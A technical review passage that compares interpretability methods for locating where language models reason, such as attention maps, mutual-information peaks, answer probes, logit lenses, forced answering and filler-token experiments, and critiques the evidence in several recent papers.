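Some researchers treat attention to the right objects as evidence of reasoning even when a model has no latent tokens. Lin and colleagues trained one version of their driving model to write its reasoning before each decision and another to give only the decision. In their example heat maps, both versions attend to the same objects, such as traffic signs that matter for the task. Lin and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that the second version reasons internally.

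A simpler explanation is that relevant objects attract attention whether or not the model is reasoning. A car leaving a car park needs to follow the exit sign, so any model that does this well has to get information from the sign, even if it has only learned to associate the sign with a right turn. A bright sign may also attract attention regardless of the task. The maps make the claim of hidden reasoning plausible, but they would look much the same if it were false.

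The same objection applies to the heat maps in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, where latent tokens attend to the cows or balloons that the model has to count. These maps show where the latent tokens get their information, but not whether the model does any counting at those tokens.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues write more cautiously that computation without written reasoning shouldn't count as evidence for any particular form of latent reasoning.

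Their interventions also show that we can learn little about what determines the decision from the objects in a heat map. In the version that reasons first, they kept the model's description of the scene but reversed direction words such as "left" and "right". The navigation score fell from 72.1% to 16.8%, so the decision mostly followed the written conclusion even when the image contradicted it. A version that decides before it explains can't depend on its explanation. Two models could therefore attend to the same sign while one bases its decision on the sign and the other on its own text.

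They also report that the image received 18% of attention in the model that reasons first and 30% in the one that decides first. Much of this difference arises because the second model has no reasoning trace to attend to when it decides. If we leave out generated text and rescale the rest, the image's share is 34% in the first model and 39% in the second.

Giving the model a different task with the same image would show whether a sign attracts attention only when it is relevant. Detecting hidden reasoning requires a task with an intermediate result. Suppose one sign says that the exit is through Zone C, and others show that Zone C is to the left and Zone D to the right. A heat map would probably highlight the signs whether or not the model works out the zone first. An experimenter could instead use activation patching to replace the vectors that encode the zone with those from a run in which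 the first sign says Zone D. If the model then turned right, it would have been using the zone as a step towards its decision.

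## Locating reasoning without attention weights

If attention weights show where a model reasons, methods that don't use them should pick out the same places in a trace. Some of these methods identify points where the model's internal vectors carry information about the answer, and others identify the point after which the answer stops changing. They often give different results for when a model settles on its answer, and researchers have rarely compared them with attention on the same traces.

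### Mutual-information peaks

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the mutual information between the model's last-layer vector at each token of a trace and its vector for the correct answer. The answer's vector came from running the model on the answer alone.

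Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors with thousands of elements, so they used a substitute called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

$$\text{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

$K_X$ is a table of the similarities, from 0 to 1, between each pair of $n$ samples of $X$, and $K_Y$ is the same for $Y$. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The value is high if samples that are similar in $X$ also tend to be similar in $Y$, for example if problems with similar hidden states at token 200 also had similar answers.

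Two details of the calculation are unclear. The paper plots values for single problems without explaining what the $n$ samples are in that case. With these similarities, the formula can't give a value above 1, yet the paper reports averages of up to 4.04. Qian and colleagues may have rescaled the values, which wouldn't change where the peaks occur within a trace.

A token counts as a peak if its value is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. If the middle half of the values lies between 0.10 and 0.14, the threshold is 0.20. Peaks made up 4.8% of tokens in R1-Llama-8B but only 0.5% in R1-Qwen-7B. The same rule would flag about 0.35% of values in normally distributed noise, so the rate in R1-Qwen-7B is close to what noise would produce. The traces averaged 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests they were capped at 512. If so, many of the peaks come from the opening of a longer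 trace.

Qian and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the vectors at the peaks to see which words occur there. The most common included "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call thinking tokens.

They also prove a limit on the probability of error, $p_e$, for a model that makes the best guess its vectors allow:

$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j} I(y;\,h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

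$H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the answer $y$, and each term of the sum is the information about $y$ that vector $h_j$ adds to the earlier vectors. However, the plotted values measure all the information at a token, including information that earlier vectors already contain. Suppose the crates trace continues "So 79 bottles remain". The vector at "So" may be highly informative because attention has just copied 79 there from an earlier token, where the subtraction happened. The plot would then show a peak at "So", even though that vector adds nothing to the sum.

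Real computation can also occur without producing a peak. The model needs 12 × 7 = 84 to solve the problem, but a vector containing 84 gives little information about the final answer unless it also contains the number of broken bottles.

### Suppressing the words at the peaks

Qian and colleagues then prevented the models from writing thinking tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell substantially, while banning the same number of other tokens had little effect. This may not be a fair control, depending on how they chose the other tokens. Thinking tokens such as "So" and "Let" are common in maths solutions, but most of a model's vocabulary never appears in one, so banning equally common tokens would be a better comparison than banning arbitrary ones.

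In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and similar words. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose or fell by less than 3.5 points for QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B, and their responses became 14–31% shorter. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from other models' outputs, lost more than 12 points. Five of the six models that Qian and colleagues analysed had also learned to reason this way, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. The banned words also differed, since Wang and colleagues allowed "So", "Let" and "Therefore".

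Banning a word tests whether writing it helps the model continue well, not whether the vector at a peak performed a computation. Qian and colleagues came closer to testing the computation by passing a vector through one layer twice, which raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by a relative 20%. But they repeated the layer whenever the model wrote a word from their list, because finding the peaks requires the correct answer. They also didn't compare this with repeating the layer at other words.

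### Reading the answer from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal vectors. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to multiple-choice questions from the trace up to a given point. Probes that saw only one token's vector performed near chance. Attention probes, which take a weighted average over all tokens so far, succeeded. The probe learns these weights itself, so they don't show what the model attends to.

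On MMLU, the probe could predict R1's final answer from the beginning of the trace, well before another language model could predict it from the text. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that. Stopping generation as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the model that read the text.

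Boppana and colleagues also looked for reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking. These were less than half as common in the traces where the probe was confident throughout. But their timing relative to changes in the probe's prediction was inconsistent. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow such changes, but this wasn't true on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come first. If words such as "Wait" marked the moments when the answer becomes clearer, we would expect a more regular pattern.

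A related tool, called a lens, converts internal vectors into probabilities for words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own output layer to vectors from earlier layers. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the answer to a question about a landmark in Australia is Canberra. At the question mark, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. The model had apparently identified the country and its capital while reading the question, so an attention map of the trace alone would place those steps too late.

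### Reading the next word instead of the answer

A probe that seems to detect the final answer may only be detecting the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial problems with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate that the text would name. They applied both just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, in correct solutions that had not yet named the right one. The probes identified the next candidate in 96.6% of cases (chance was about 23%) and the final answer in 22.1% (chance was about 19%).

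The probe could decode the final answer only when the model was about to state it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before that mention.

The result was different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where probes beat a simple baseline by 63 points for the final answer and 23 points for the next option. The probes could read the final answer before the trace had mentioned any option. Because the model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result.

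They also replaced the internal vector just before one candidate's name with a vector from just before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. Replacing a vector can therefore change the next word with almost no effect on the answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests whether models use the answer information that a lens detects. In a 32-billion-parameter R1 model, removing the direction associated with the answer word changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on ProsQA, a logic benchmark. The direction therefore matters, but the output layer also uses it to write the answer, so removing it could disrupt the answer even if the model had not settled on one earlier.

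### When the answer stops changing

Forced answering needs no trained probe. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used it after every sentence on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence $i$. Every trace has a largest increase, so finding a boundary proves little. But in GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the change was usually abrupt. Gemma-4-26B typically reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. These figures exclude problems the models answered correctly without reasoning, so they don't simply reflect easy questions.

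Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If brief fluctuations are ignored, the model never changed its answer in 99% of queries that required choosing a software tool, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of maths problems. On the maths problems, about half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change that lasted.

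In other studies, the decision comes later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that when models are forced to answer arithmetic problems partway through the trace, their answers usually become correct and stay correct only near the end. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could confidently read the final answer at only a few positions, which tended to be near the end in maths and logic problems. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning steps on GSM8K stop influencing the prediction about 85% of the way through. Models therefore often commit early, but not always, and the timing depends on the model, the task and the test.

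### Attention after the answer has settled

Suppose the crates trace has reached 79, and a forced answer would also be 79. The model then writes "Let me check: 84 − 5 = 79", and its attention returns to 84 and 5. This attention can't have produced 79, but it may be part of a real check. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so forced answering can't distinguish it from text that makes no difference.

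An experiment by Scalena and colleagues gives some evidence on this. They changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME 2025 by up to 5 and tested whether the final answer stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Only after the boundary, full trace kept | Before the boundary, later text removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% of answers unchanged | 61% unchanged |
| 50% | 72% unchanged | 27% unchanged |

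They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect. But 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the model was evidently still using some of that text. The comparison is also uneven. When the errors came late, the model still had the correct early calculations, but when they came early, it had no later text that might contain the right numbers. Keeping the later text in both cases would be fairer.

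A model may also still have to read an answer after settling on it. Chen and colleagues found a diagonal pattern that may indicate that answer tokens copy from the trace. If they do, the model attends to 79 long after it did the subtraction.

### Filler tokens and distributed computation

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, carry no information about a problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted them between the question and the answer and didn't let models write any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 71.8% to 81.8%. Several other models didn't improve.

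Baherwani and colleagues then blocked some of the filler tokens' attention in Qwen3-235B, which changed accuracy by no more than 1 to 2 points in their main tests. In one of these tests, accuracy was 57.3% without filler tokens and 60.9% with them. It was still 60.7% when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question or anything else before them, so the gain can't have come from working on the problem at the filler positions. They suggest that the extra tokens may help by changing positions or redistributing attention. In the other main tests, filler tokens hadn't raised accuracy, so those tests couldn't show whether blocking attention removes a gain.

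On a task of counting variables in computer code, a list of animal names helped Qwen3-235B more than a list of Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the internal vectors for the whole animal list into the early layers of a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying the vector at any single position recovered essentially nothing. A probe predicted the answer with up to 70% accuracy from vectors averaged over the whole list, where chance was 20%, but found no meaningful signal at a single position.

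For example, suppose each of 100 positions carries a signal of size 0.1 with independent noise of size 1. The signal is almost impossible to detect at any one position. Averaging all 100 positions leaves the signal at 0.1 but reduces the noise to 0.1, which makes the signal much easier to detect.

A search for one heavily attended position would miss a computation spread thinly across many positions, because the heat map would have no bright spot. Blocking the positions one at a time would also have little effect, because each holds too little information to matter alone. An experimenter therefore has to test them as a group. In the small CODI model, by contrast, blocking one latent token had little effect because several others each held nearly the whole intermediate result.

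### What each method can detect

The table compares the methods by whether they can show where a model produces a result, where it reads one, or what the answer depends on.

| Method | What it detects | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Reading | One pass over the finished trace | Large weights on tokens that contribute little |
| Mutual-information peaks | Production at or before the peak, if the peak is real | One pass per trace, plus the correct answers | Treats copied information as new |
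| Probes and lenses | Production at or before the readout | Training on labelled traces for probes, then little per token | May read the next word, or information the model doesn't use |
| Forced answering | Production at or before the point where the answer appears | One short answer per sentence | Misses early steps that pay off later |
| Resampling | Dependence on a written sentence | Many full continuations per sentence | Misses steps that the model would reach anyway |
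| Attention knockout | Dependence on reading certain positions | One pass per blocked segment | Misses information that takes another route |
| Activation patching | Dependence on the vectors at one site | Two reference runs, then one per site | Misses information spread over many sites |

Sampling continuations takes far more compute than forcing answers. For a typical 144-sentence trace in *Thought Anchors*, sampling 100 continuations from every sentence generates roughly 30 million tokens, while forcing one answer per sentence generates only 144 short answers.

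None of these methods shows directly where a result was produced. A successful probe gives the latest time at which the result could have been produced, but a failed probe at an earlier point doesn't show that the result was absent there. When some of their probes failed to train properly, Han and colleagues declined to treat those failures as evidence that the model lacked the information.

*Thought Anchors* still provides the most direct comparison with attention on the same traces. Its receiver-head scores were only weakly related to the effects of resampling and of blocking attention. No published study appears to compare mutual-information peaks, answer probes or commitment boundaries with the model's own attention in this way.

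Separate studies appear to agree somewhat. Receiver heads attend more to sentences that plan or express doubt, and mutual-information peaks often fall on "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". But these words usually begin sentences, and *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* found that attention also reaches further back at the start of a new phrase. The methods could agree because they all respond to sentence boundaries. A direct test would record all the measures on the same traces and compare their peaks with ordinary sentence openings at similar positions.

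Probes could also show whether attention provides information that the vectors don't. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict which sentences a model needs for the correct answer, and the probes worked even before the model had written the later sentences. A receiver-head score can't be computed that early, because it measures attention from those later sentences. Researchers could compute a probe score and a receiver-head score for each sentence, then delete the sentences on which the scores disagree and see which score better predicts the change in the answer.
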